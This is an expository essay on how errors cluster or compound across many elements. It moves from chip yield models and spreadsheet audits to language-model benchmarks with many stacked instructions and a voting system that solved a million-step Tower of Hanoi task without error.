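Manufacturers of integrated circuits had the same problem in the 1960s. A chip without spare components fails if any one of its components is faulty, so the share of good chips, called the yield, should be (1 − p)^n, or nearly e^(−m), where m is the average number of faults per chip. For large chips, this estimate was much too low. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of course notes on chip manufacturing, explains that when defects cluster on some chips, they leave others relatively free.

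Murphy (1964), in *Cost-size optima of monolithic integrated circuits*, a paper from Bell Telephone Laboratories, allowed for differences in defect density between chips by giving each chip its own expected number of faults, λ, and averaging e^(−λ) over all chips. He assumed that λ followed a triangular distribution from zero to twice its average, m, which gives a yield of ((1 − e^(−m))/m)^2. In 1967, Seeds proposed an exponential distribution, in which low values are the most common and a few are very high. This gives a yield of 1/(1 + m).

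The version that lasted uses a gamma distribution, a family of curves with an adjustable shape. If k is the shape parameter and m the mean, the density of λ is proportional to λ^(k−1) × e^(−λk/m). Multiplying it by e^(−λ), the chance that a chip with that λ is free of faults, changes only the exponent, from λk/m to λ(1 + k/m). The total area under a curve of this type is proportional to the coefficient of λ in the exponent, raised to the power −k. Dividing the area after the multiplication by the area before it gives the average chance of being free of faults:

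P(no errors) = (1 + m/k)^(−k)

The number of faults per chip then has a negative binomial distribution, with stronger clustering for smaller k. If an artifact averages two errors, the chance that it has none is 50.8% for k = 0.36, 33.3% for k = 1, and 18.6% for k = 5. As k becomes very large, all the artifacts have nearly the same λ and the chance falls to e^(−2), or 13.5%, as in the simple formula.

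The variance of the number of errors is m + m²/k, so k can be estimated from counts as k = m²/(variance − m). *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture* (Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Rudnev) gives typical values for chips between about 0.3 and 7. For a chip with 64 million components, each with a one in ten million chance of being faulty, the paper's simple formula gives a yield of 0.12%, while the negative binomial with strong clustering (k = 0.2) gives 49%.

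Stapper (1975), in *On a composite model to the IC yield problem*, showed that the two-parameter negative binomial fitted a well-known set of yield data as well as a rival model with more parameters. The American semiconductor industry adopted the negative binomial for its technology roadmap in 1997, according to an article in Semiconductor Digest. Stapper (1991), in *On Murphy's yield integral*, wrote of the "eventual shortcomings and demise" of Murphy's version, but Leachman says that manufacturers still often use it when they lack the defect data to estimate k.

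The formula has also passed a test on data not used to fit it. Tegethoff and Chen (1995), in *A Clustered Yield Model for SMT Boards and MCM's*, studied four circuit boards that Hewlett-Packard made in high volume, with between 4,239 and 11,490 solder joints each. The simple formula underestimated the yield of all four, by a factor of two for the smallest board and ten for the largest. They then estimated k at 0.35 to 0.45 from defect counts on two of the boards, and applied 0.4 to all four.

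| Board | Solder joints | Simple formula, as a share of actual yield | With clustering (k = 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (used to estimate k) | 4,239 | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | 6,832 | 44% | 105% |
| 3 (used to estimate k) | 11,490 | 10% | 98% |
| 4 | 6,202 | 32% | 65% |

Board 2 is the best evidence for the formula, which predicted its yield to within about 5% using a k measured on other boards. A k from other boards worked less well for Board 4, which lacked the most finely spaced components. Tegethoff and Chen report that Board 4 had a smaller k, meaning its defects clustered more. Using a k from the denser boards therefore gave too low a predicted yield, although it was still much closer than the simple formula's prediction.

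Tegethoff and Chen used the negative binomial only for solder defects, because faulty components and misplaced parts did not cluster. They calculated a separate yield for each kind of defect and multiplied the yields together. Spreadsheet errors may well divide similarly, into scattered typing slips and clusters that come from a single misunderstanding.

### Applying the formula to the workbooks

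The observed counts for the 25 workbooks are most probable when k is 0.36. This table compares the prediction from that value with one that assumes independent errors at a common rate. Both predictions use a mean of 4.68 errors.

| Errors in the workbook | Observed workbooks | Independent errors | Clustered errors (k = 0.36) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| 1 to 4 | 10 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
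| 5 to 10 | 3 | 12.3 | 3.9 |
| 11 or more | 3 | 0.2 | 3.6 |

The simple formula underestimates both the number of clean workbooks and the number with more than ten errors, predicting almost none of either. The negative binomial gets both about right. With the same mean, the older chip formulas would give 1.1 clean workbooks (Murphy) and 4.4 (Seeds), so spreadsheet errors in this sample cluster more strongly than either formula predicts. They also cluster more than defects in a typical chip factory, if Bohn (1995) is right that the variance there may be ten times the mean.

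This agreement is weaker evidence than the result for Hewlett-Packard's board 2, because k was estimated from the same 25 workbooks. Estimating k from the mean and variance, as the chip makers do, gives 0.26 and predicts 11.7 clean workbooks. Leaving out the small consulting company gives a k of about 0.55. For the audit of 50 workbooks, a k of about 1.1 reproduces the seven clean ones, but this is not a test, because some value of k would reproduce any share of clean workbooks between the simple formula's prediction and 100%.

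The value of 0.36 also includes the effect of size, so it overstates how much authors differ and would be a poor choice for predicting errors in artifacts that are all the same size. When students in the laboratory all built the same small spreadsheet, their errors hardly clustered. In Panko's wall experiment there were 0.42 errors per spreadsheet. With k = 0.36, 24% of the spreadsheets would have contained an error, but 38% did, slightly more than independence predicts. The income statement, where errors clustered mildly, corresponds to a k of about 2.

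Leachman also points out that a yield alone does not determine both the defect rate and k. The same is true of spreadsheets. If 36% of workbooks are clean, the average across all workbooks could be 1.0 independent errors, or 4.7 clustered errors with k = 0.4. Nobody can work out the error rate from a survey that reports only the share of faulty spreadsheets without also knowing how the errors cluster.

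### The version for a fixed number of elements

The negative binomial has no upper limit on the number of errors, which is harmless for a chip with millions of components but less natural for a contract with 30 clauses. The finite version gives each artifact its own p, which varies between 0 and 1 according to a beta distribution. This distribution has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). The number of errors among n elements is then beta-binomial, and the chance that all n are right is

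P(no errors) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next element is right, given that all the earlier ones were. These chances rise along the chain because every correct element is evidence that the artifact has a careful author. With α = 1 and β = 49, the average error rate is 2%, and the first element has a 49/50 chance of being right. The second has a 50/51 chance if the first is right, and the hundredth has a 148/149 chance if all the others are. When we multiply these fractions, most of the numbers cancel, leaving 49/149, or 32.9%. So P is 67.1%, compared with 86.7% for a fixed rate of 2%. The negative binomial with k = 1 and an average of two errors gives nearly the same answer, 66.7%. When p is small and n is large, α corresponds to k.

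In *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics*, Bradley and McDaid (2009) use the beta distribution to decide when a reviewer can stop checking formulas. The reviewer starts with a guess about the error rate, expressed as α and β, then adds one to α for each wrong formula and one to β for each correct one. In their example, the guess is α = 2 and β = 8, an average error rate of 20%. The reviewer checks 20 formulas and finds two errors, which gives α = 4 and β = 26, an average of 13%.

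They tried this on three spreadsheets from one college that dealt with research project finances, starting from α = 5 and β = 95. For one, the probability that the remaining formulas had an error rate below 5% stayed above 95% after the first 100 unique formulas. For another, that probability was only 20% at the end. Even similar spreadsheets from a single institution can evidently differ a great deal, and a partial review of the spreadsheet in question is more informative than an average from other people's.

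Bradley and McDaid assume that errors within a spreadsheet are independent once its error rate is fixed, but they acknowledge that this may not hold for formulas that use the same functions or sit close together. For the same reason, they treat a block of adjacent copies of a formula as one formula. They also assume that the reviewer notices every error, although no reviewer does.

### The firm with five clean workbooks

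Powell and colleagues described the small consulting company's workbooks as "works of art" and credited its highly educated staff and a culture that demanded excellence. The auditors raised five issues about them, compared with 376 about the other 20 workbooks. Croll, who chaired the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, argued in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) that nobody produces a large error-free spreadsheet by chance, so the company must have had a systematic process for eliminating errors.

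He supported this with a regression that compared the five workbooks with the other 20, and reported that the chance of such a result by luck was about 0.03%. He also proposed the Clean Sheet Test, in which an inspector picks five of an organisation's spreadsheets at random and looks for errors. If a quarter of all corporate spreadsheets are error-free, the chance of finding five clean ones by luck is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%. If only errors that affect a number count, 45% of the other 20 workbooks were clean, and the chance rises to 0.45^5, or 1.8%. Croll suggests that an organisation with five spreadsheets free of such errors would appear to have its spreadsheets under control.

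The 0.03% figure overstates how unusual the company's result was, because Croll chose the company after seeing that it had no errors. If nine clean workbooks were dealt out at random among five organisations with five workbooks each, some organisation would have all five clean 1.2% of the time. That is forty times Croll's figure, but still low enough to suggest that the company really was better than the others. The quarter is also slightly too high, since only four of the 20 other workbooks (20%) were clean.

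Those four workbooks count against his claim that a clean spreadsheet requires a special process. They came from three organisations that also produced workbooks with up to 44 errors. Powell and colleagues found that very few of the developers they interviewed had any formal approach to testing, and most did no testing as such. If error rates vary as much as they seem to, a fair number of clean workbooks will come from people who are careful or have an easy task.

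Five clean workbooks limit how error-prone the company can be. If its workbooks had an average of m independent errors that an auditor would find, the chance that all five were clean would be e^(−5m), which falls below 5% once m exceeds 0.6. The other four organisations averaged 5.9 errors per workbook, so the company was probably making at most a tenth as many. But its workbooks may have been smaller, and the volunteers chose which ones to submit, whereas Croll's test requires the inspector to choose at random.

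Powell and colleagues had the impression that companies did not put their best resources into high-risk spreadsheets, so a good record did not seem to reflect greater care with important work. One of the best workbooks scheduled staff at a medical practice, where a mistake might give somebody two adjacent shifts. Some of the most error-prone workbooks calculated a financial firm's tax liabilities, which ran to billions of dollars.

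### Errors the auditors missed

Aurigemma and Panko (2010) argue in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* that the audit of 50 workbooks may have missed errors in some of the workbooks it found clean. The auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each workbook, including the time to run the software and record the errors. Commercial inspections, in Panko's experience, take a team of three to five people about 50 hours each. The auditors also had no developer to explain what a workbook was for, which makes planning errors particularly hard to recognise.

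In an experiment, Aurigemma and Panko gave each of 44 students a spreadsheet from an earlier class and asked them to look for errors. The students found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%. They found 69% of the errors where someone had the right plan but typed the wrong thing, and 48% of those where the plan was wrong. The error rate of 0.87% is therefore almost certainly too low, as Powell and colleagues acknowledge. At a detection rate of 56%, the true rate would be about 1.6%.

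Missed errors have much less effect on the evidence for clustering. If errors were independent and auditors missed 44% of them at random, the errors they found would also be independent, and each of the 25 workbooks would still have only a 0.9% chance of appearing clean. Random misses lower the average count, but they can't create apparent clustering unless auditors are far more thorough with some workbooks than with others.

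If the negative binomial is right, allowing for missed errors only slightly reduces the number of clean workbooks. With k = 0.36 and a detection rate of 56%, the true average would be 8.4 errors per workbook, and 7.9 of the 25 workbooks would be clean, though 9.7 would appear to be. That would mean one or two of the nine workbooks that appeared clean had hidden errors. The 25-workbook audit should have found more than 56% of the errors, because two people checked each workbook. If each independently found 56%, together they would have found 81%. The objection is stronger against the earlier audit, where the same calculation with k = 1.1 suggests that only about four of the seven workbooks that appeared clean had no errors.

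## Language models given up to ten instructions at once

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, allow a cleaner test than workbook audits, because auditors miss some errors and cannot choose how many formulas a workbook has. Researchers can give a model the same task with one to ten instructions, and a program can check each instruction in every answer. In this test, the answer is the whole and each instruction is an element.

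*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) describes ManyIFEval, a benchmark of 216 short writing tasks, each in ten versions with one to ten added instructions. The instructions come from a pool of 15 and cover things like length, punctuation, capital letters and words to include or avoid. The researchers started from the 25 instructions in an older benchmark, IFEval, and dropped those that were hard to combine or that models rarely followed. They combined only instructions that a single answer can satisfy together.

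For one prompt, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o had to write a blog post about sleeping well with exactly two bullet points, at least six uses of the letter m, two placeholders in square brackets, at least 400 words, and neither of two forbidden words. It wrote at least four bullet points, so the whole answer was wrong.

### Success per instruction and on all instructions

Harada and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025. For each number of instructions, they measured the share of individual instructions that a model followed (1 − p) and the share of answers that followed every instruction (1 − P).

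GPT-4o followed all five instructions in 57.4% of answers when given five, and all ten in 21.3% when given ten. If errors were independent and the error rate per instruction stayed the same, ten instructions would be like two sets of five, and GPT-4o would have followed all ten in 0.574², or 32.9%, of answers. All ten models scored lower with ten instructions than the square of their score with five.

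| Instructions | Success per instruction | Success on all | Predicted from the 94% at one instruction | Predicted from the rate in the same row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 90% | 73% | 83% | 73% |
| 5 | 89% | 57% | 73% | 56% |
| 7 | 88% | 39% | 65% | 41% |
| 10 | 85% | 21% | 54% | 20% |

The errors look independent, and the formula works well here if p comes from prompts with the same number of instructions. It fails if p comes from prompts with a single instruction, because GPT-4o's error rate per instruction rose from 6% to 15% as the list grew.

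The other models had the same problem to very different degrees.

| Model | Error rate at 1 instruction | Error rate at 10 | Success on all ten, predicted from the rate at 1 | Predicted from the rate at 10 | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 0% | 2% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 7% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 8% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
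| DeepSeek-V3 | 4% | 13% | 66% | 25% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5% | 25% | 60% | 6% | 2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B both had a 5% error rate when given a single instruction, but when given ten at once, Claude followed all of them in 48% of answers and Qwen in 2%. Claude's error rate per instruction rose only to 7%, but that made its share of fully correct answers 12 percentage points lower than it would have been at 5%. An error rate measured on small pieces of work is therefore a poor basis for comparing the people or models that produce large ones.

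Most of the observed figures are slightly below those predicted from the rate at ten instructions. Rounding explains some of the gap, since changing the rate by half a percentage point changes the prediction by up to about four points. Differences in the rate between instructions in the same answer should also contribute, because they always raise P. GPT-4o's success rate on single instructions ranged from 62% for using a letter a set number of times to 100% for adding a title or avoiding commas. These rates are rough, because the 216 prompts included each of the 15 instructions only about 14 times on average.

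The mix of instructions may also explain part of the rise in the error rate. The plain average of GPT-4o's 15 single-instruction rates is 90%, lower than the 94% in the table, so easy instructions must have been more common in the one-instruction prompts. A prompt with ten of the 15 must include some of the hard ones. If each instruction's success rate stayed the same when others were added, GPT-4o would follow all ten instructions in a random draw about 35% of the time. It did so 21% of the time, so the mix does not explain the whole rise.

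The measured error rate also depends on how the answers are checked. When Harada and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of a program to judge the answers, it passed 81.5% of answers to prompts with five instructions and 65.7% of answers to prompts with ten. The second figure is close to the square of the first, 66.4%, so a researcher who relied on this lenient judge would have concluded that the error rate was constant at about 4% per instruction.

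### Code with six style rules

StyleMBPP, a second benchmark in the same paper, tests models on writing short Python programs that follow one to six style rules. GPT-4o's success rate per rule was 93% with one rule and 94% with six, and 68% of its programs followed all six rules when given six. For six rules, the formula predicts 69% using the six-rule rate and 65% using the one-rule rate, so a constant rate was a good assumption for this model and task.

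When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given six rules at once, it followed 80% of them. If it had followed each rule 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would have followed all six 26% of the time. The observed rate was 1%. Nearly all of the difference comes from a limit of 79 characters per line, which Claude respected 97% of the time when it was the only rule but 2% of the time alongside the other five. The success rate for the whole set can't be higher than the rate for its least-followed rule, and an average over all the rules hides such a low rate. The line limit may have conflicted with another rule, since the same prompts require a licence notice, whose standard wording has long lines.

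### Three ways to predict success on all instructions

Harada and colleagues then tried to predict the share of perfect answers without testing every combination. They fitted each prediction method on about half of the prompts and tested it on the rest, which had different tasks. The table gives each method's average error over six models, in percentage points.

| Method | ManyIFEval, 5 instructions | ManyIFEval, 10 | StyleMBPP, 3 | StyleMBPP, 6 |
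| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of each instruction's rate when given alone | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
| Product of each instruction's rate among n instructions | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Beta-binomial | 5 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| Logistic regression on the number of instructions | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The products are the paper's naive estimators, which amount to Lusser's rule. With rates from single instructions, they are off by 34 points at ten instructions. They use a separate rate for each instruction, so differences in difficulty can't be the main reason that the constant-rate formula fails. With rates measured at the right n, they are off by only two points. That is good evidence of independence, and better than the laboratory spreadsheets could provide, because the rates and the shares of perfect answers come from different prompts. But rates measured at n are no use for forecasting, since anyone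 who has them has already seen the answers they want to predict.

The beta-binomial model predicted results well on the writing tasks but badly for six style rules. Its predicted curve flattens as the number of instructions grows, whereas several language models' results on StyleMBPP fell more steeply as the number of rules approached six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results fell from 48% with four rules to 29% with five and 1% with six.

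Logistic regression fits a curve in which each additional instruction reduces the odds of a perfect answer by the same factor, without assuming anything about single instructions. GPT-4o's odds fell from 1.35 at five instructions to 0.27 at ten, or by about 27% per instruction. The method's forecast for ten instructions was off by two points when its training data included prompts with ten. When Harada and colleagues trained it on only one to five instructions, its forecasts for ten were unreliable, with an average error of 15 points and wide differences between models.

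### More instructions and newer models

Several researchers repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer models and harder instructions. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints from 36 types, and a program checked each constraint. Some were demanding, such as including a sentence that correctly reports its own word count.

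GPT-5.5, the best model, satisfied every constraint in at least half of its answers when given up to six constraints, but not when given seven. If its errors were independent, that corresponds to an error rate of about 10% per constraint. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, fell below half with two constraints, so newer models have improved on this test. Comparisons with ManyIFEval mean little, because Vasileva's models averaged only 71% on a single constraint.

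Vasileva also found that success per constraint, averaged over the models, was close to 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1), where k is the number of constraints. She fitted this formula to answers with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the averages for nine to 12 within 0.2 percentage points. When success per element has the form s × d^(n−1) and errors are independent, the chance that all n elements are right is s^n × d^(n(n−1)). The exponent of d grows with the square of n, so this chance falls faster than it would at a constant error rate. With GPT-4o's figures for one and ten instructions in ManyIFEval, the formula gives a 0.4% chance of following all of 20 instructions, compared with 3.9% if the error rate stayed at 15%.

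The decline was much slower for some models than for others. With each added constraint, the success rate per constraint fell to 97.7% of its previous value for Claude 4.7 Opus and to 72.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For ten of the 15 models, the rate stopped falling before 12 constraints because they kept following a few simple ones. The average curve therefore does not describe individual models well.

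According to Vasileva, failures are nearly independent, so the rate of success on all constraints is about the product of the separate rates. Given eight constraints, the models satisfied 40.7% of them on average, which would imply satisfying all eight in only 0.08% of answers (0.407^8). They did so in 5.7%. Most of the gap comes from averaging over very unequal models. If only the two best of the 15 models ever satisfied all eight, and did so 40% of the time, the average would be 5.3%. Averaging over careful and careless spreadsheet authors has the same effect.

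Vasileva's direct evidence for independence is that, within one model, the correlation between failures on two constraints averages 0.067, where zero means independence. Even this weak correlation has an effect over many elements. If each element has a 10% error rate and every pair has this correlation, the beta-binomial distribution gives a 45% chance that ten elements are all correct, compared with 35% under independence. She traces the remaining correlation to shared features of the text, since an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on that number.

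*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which tested three commercial models, instead attributes the failures to interference between instructions. It proposes having a model rewrite the list once, grouping related instructions and merging redundant ones. This helped weak models a great deal, but strong models either did not improve or got worse.

For *SWE-IF* (2026), Zhong, Zhou and colleagues added up to five style rules to 2,195 programming problems and tested 31 models. With all five rules in a single prompt, the best success rates were 46.75% on practical programming tasks (Claude 4 Opus) and 40.95% on contest problems (GPT-5). Success falls as rules are added, which Zhong and colleagues explain as multiplication of the separate probabilities. Raising the success rate on one rule to the fifth power gives a fair approximation, but for the seven leading models it overestimates success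 on the practical tasks by 3 to 14 points and underestimates it on the contest problems by 2 to 6. Perhaps some contest problems require intricate code that breaks several rules at once, so that more of the other programs break none.

Adding instructions can also cause errors in parts of the output that those instructions don't concern. With five style rules in the prompt, the share of practical tasks on which the program worked fell by an average of 5.8% of its original value. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) cites earlier research in which a model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 93% to 27% when it also had to follow a requirement about form.

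Errors cluster far more when models do longer jobs. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as coding agents, which edit files and run commands in a software project. Each task had a list of about 33 yes-or-no checks, covering instructions from the user, the project's files and the agent software. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 85.6% of checks and completed 28.1% of tasks without a failure. If errors were independent, a model with that pass rate would complete only 0.6% of tasks with 33 checks. The true number of checks per task is lower, because the researchers left out those that did not apply, but even with 20 checks the figure would be only 4.5%. About eight independent checks would give the observed 28.1%. Language models judged the results, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

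In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. With 80 rules, none of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5, produced a perfect answer in 160 attempts each, so each model's true success rate was very probably below 1.9%. If errors are independent, an error rate of 5% per rule is enough to make the success rate that low, so the result does not show that the error rate per rule had risen. Eliav also describes a 2025 study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues with up to 500 instructions, each requiring a particular keyword. The strongest of its 20 models had a steady success rate up to some number of instructions and declined more sharply beyond it.

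*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) uses a similar idea to compare seven models. It defines a model's instruction capacity as the largest number of word-replacement rules at which the model still gets a given share of replacements right. This figure is more useful than a single error rate because it includes the number of rules at which the rate applies.

### Key tokens

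Language models often write several coherent pages, although Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, claimed in 2023 that their long answers are almost never right. Models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and he argued that errors must therefore accumulate as in the constant-rate formula, with tokens as the elements.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the calculation counts the wrong elements. Only a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant parts of the text, and the rest are easy to predict from their surroundings. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, the chance of a correct answer is about

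(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate for key tokens and e_non the much lower rate for the others. Key tokens are to an answer roughly what root formulas are to a spreadsheet.

One study found that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. How well a model predicted those tokens correlated closely with its performance on long tasks, while how well it predicted the other 91% had almost no correlation. In another study, changing a carefully chosen 5% to 10% of tokens was enough to reverse a model's decisions.

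These findings support a smaller n, but not the paper's stronger claim that k grows more slowly than n and may stop growing. If key tokens are always 9% of the text, accuracy still decays exponentially, though more slowly. With a 1% error rate per key token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 40% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens 0.01% of the time. If k instead stops at 90, the longer answer is also right 40% of the time, provided the other tokens are practically never wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates on a single benchmark, so their curves are not fitted to data.

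### A formula with a threshold

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) fit a formula to about 200,000 prompts. Transformers, the design behind most language models, use a mechanism called attention to determine how much weight each earlier token gets when the model produces the next one. Raju and Netrapalli assume that attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, so that small inaccuracies build up inside the model, and that an output is wrong once the total inaccuracy crosses a threshold.

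They treat the largest inaccuracy during a task as a sum of q independent components, each normally distributed around zero. They assume that its typical size grows in proportion to the task's length, c, because similar inaccuracies add up instead of cancelling out. The chance that it stays below the threshold is then

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r measures the noise per token. The ratio of the two gamma functions is the share of a gamma distribution that lies below the point q/(2rc²). With q = 2 it simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). This table compares that version, with r = 0.0001, to a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at a length of 100.

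| Length (c) | Threshold formula | Constant error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | >99.99% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 40.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Under the threshold formula, accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks, drops quickly and then levels off. Someone who measured the error rate on tasks of length 50 and assumed it was constant would expect 93% accuracy at length 200, but the formula gives 22%.

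Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, including reversing a list, multiplying numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They report that their formula fits nearly all the results well, while a constant error rate per token fits them poorly. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fitted when they made the model follow a fixed procedure. Labelling each digit with its position improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's multiplication, which is expected if attention to the wrong tokens causes the errors.

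The fit is weaker evidence for the mechanism than for the shape of the curve. Each model and task has its own fitted r and q, so the formula describes existing measurements but does not predict new cases. A version in which the inaccuracies partly cancel out, so that they grow only with the square root of the length, fits equally well on average. All eight tasks are also repetitive and use a small set of symbols, and the paper leaves open whether the formula applies to other kinds of task. The formula does not easily extend to ManyIFEval. With q = 2 and r chosen to match GPT-4o's result at five instructions, it predicts 19% success at ten, close to the observed 21%, but 91% at three, where GPT-4o achieved 73%.

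## A million-step task solved without error, and 27 programs that failed together

One system kept errors from compounding over a million steps in the Tower of Hanoi, one of the eight tasks in Raju and Netrapalli's tests. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution has 2^D − 1 moves. In tests from 2025, leading language models usually managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added.

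*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. At an error rate of 0.1% per move, the chance of doing that without checking is about 1 in 10^456.

### Voting on every move

MAKER calls a language model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies with its move and the new position, which go into the next prompt.

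This division still leaves a million chances to make a mistake. But repeating a single move takes little compute, so the system can ask for the same move several times and compare the answers. MAKER keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other and then adopts it.

To find the chance that the right answer wins, suppose that each sample is right with probability p and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, with probability 1 − p. (In this formula p is the chance of being right, not the error rate.) If the right answer wins after j votes for the wrong one, it has j + k votes, and any particular sequence of such votes has probability p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(j+k) × p^j. Whatever j is, the original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its reverse. The odds in favour of the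 right answer are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, and

P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99 and a required lead of k = 3 votes, MAKER would choose a wrong move about once in 970,000 steps. The 20-disk puzzle would then have slightly more than one expected error, and the probability of a perfect run would be 34%. With k = 4, the error rate falls to one in 96 million and the probability of a perfect run rises to 99%. Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by about 99.

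| Share of samples that are wrong | Perfect run, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | <0.01% | 35.0% | 99.9% | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 1% | <0.01% | <0.01% | 33.9% | 98.9% | >99.99% |
| 10% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | 97.6% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If 1% of samples are wrong, a lead of k = 5 gives a 95% chance of a perfect run over nearly 500 million steps, with about five samples per step. So few samples are enough only because the steps are small. Two samples that each cover 1,000 moves rarely agree on all of them, and by Meyerson and colleagues' formula, using pieces that large would multiply the computation by about 23,000 at the same error rate.

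Voting also improves on the retry procedure that Liu and colleagues analysed, because taking more samples makes the adopted answers more reliable.

### The 20-disk run

Meyerson and colleagues first measured error rates on random samples of moves. For a given model, the rate hardly changed as they added disks, whereas error rates did change when models received longer lists of instructions. The likely reason for the difference is that the model makes only one move per call, however long the whole puzzle is.

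They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, because its price and accuracy made it the cheapest of OpenAI's models for the whole job. o3-mini made fewer errors but would have cost more. They calculated that GPT-4.1-mini needed k = 3 for a 95% chance of a perfect run. By the formula, k = 3 corresponds to an error rate between 0.02% and 0.36% per sample.

MAKER also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format before counting votes, because both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

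The system got all 1,048,575 moves right. A single success is weak evidence about the success rate, since a system that succeeds one time in ten will sometimes succeed on the first try. The voting records are better evidence because, after the first three rounds, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts when errors are rare and mostly unrelated.

### Conditions for voting

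Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Suppose that at one move the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. With k = 3, the right answer wins 23% of the time, and with k = 10 it wins 1.7% of the time. One such move in a million would cap the whole run's chance of success at those figures, and a larger k would lower it further.

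Errors must also differ between attempts at the same step. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got no move wrong both times. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because at an error rate of 0.1% each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if each error had a one in four chance of recurring, there would be no repeats about 6% of the time.

Repeated errors did appear in the full run, which was a larger test. If errors were independent and equally likely on every move, the first two votes should both be wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. The number was much higher when the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and it fell when they discarded those answers. This reduction mattered more than the improvement in the average error rate, which was too small to change the required k.

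Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other move, before the right answer won. The model had to read a list of disks for each peg, ordered from bottom to top. In some samples it mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one and proposed moving disk 13 onto disk 14, although ten smaller disks lay on top of disk 14. Two wrong answers made this illegal move but recorded different positions afterwards, so MAKER counted them as separate candidates. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples to make such shared misreadings less likely.

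MAKER received its plan in the prompt, so the experiment tested only whether the model could carry out instructions. The researchers could also measure the error rate in advance because the strategy determines the correct move at every position. Most work has neither advantage. In a preliminary experiment without a given plan, a version of MAKER split multiplication problems into parts and voted on each split. It solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers once k was large enough. That is promising, but multiplication has a well-known procedure and a single right answer.

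### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers had proposed voting in the 1970s, under the name N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. If the programs fail independently, a majority of three will almost never be wrong. The idea attracted designers of safety-critical systems, and Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

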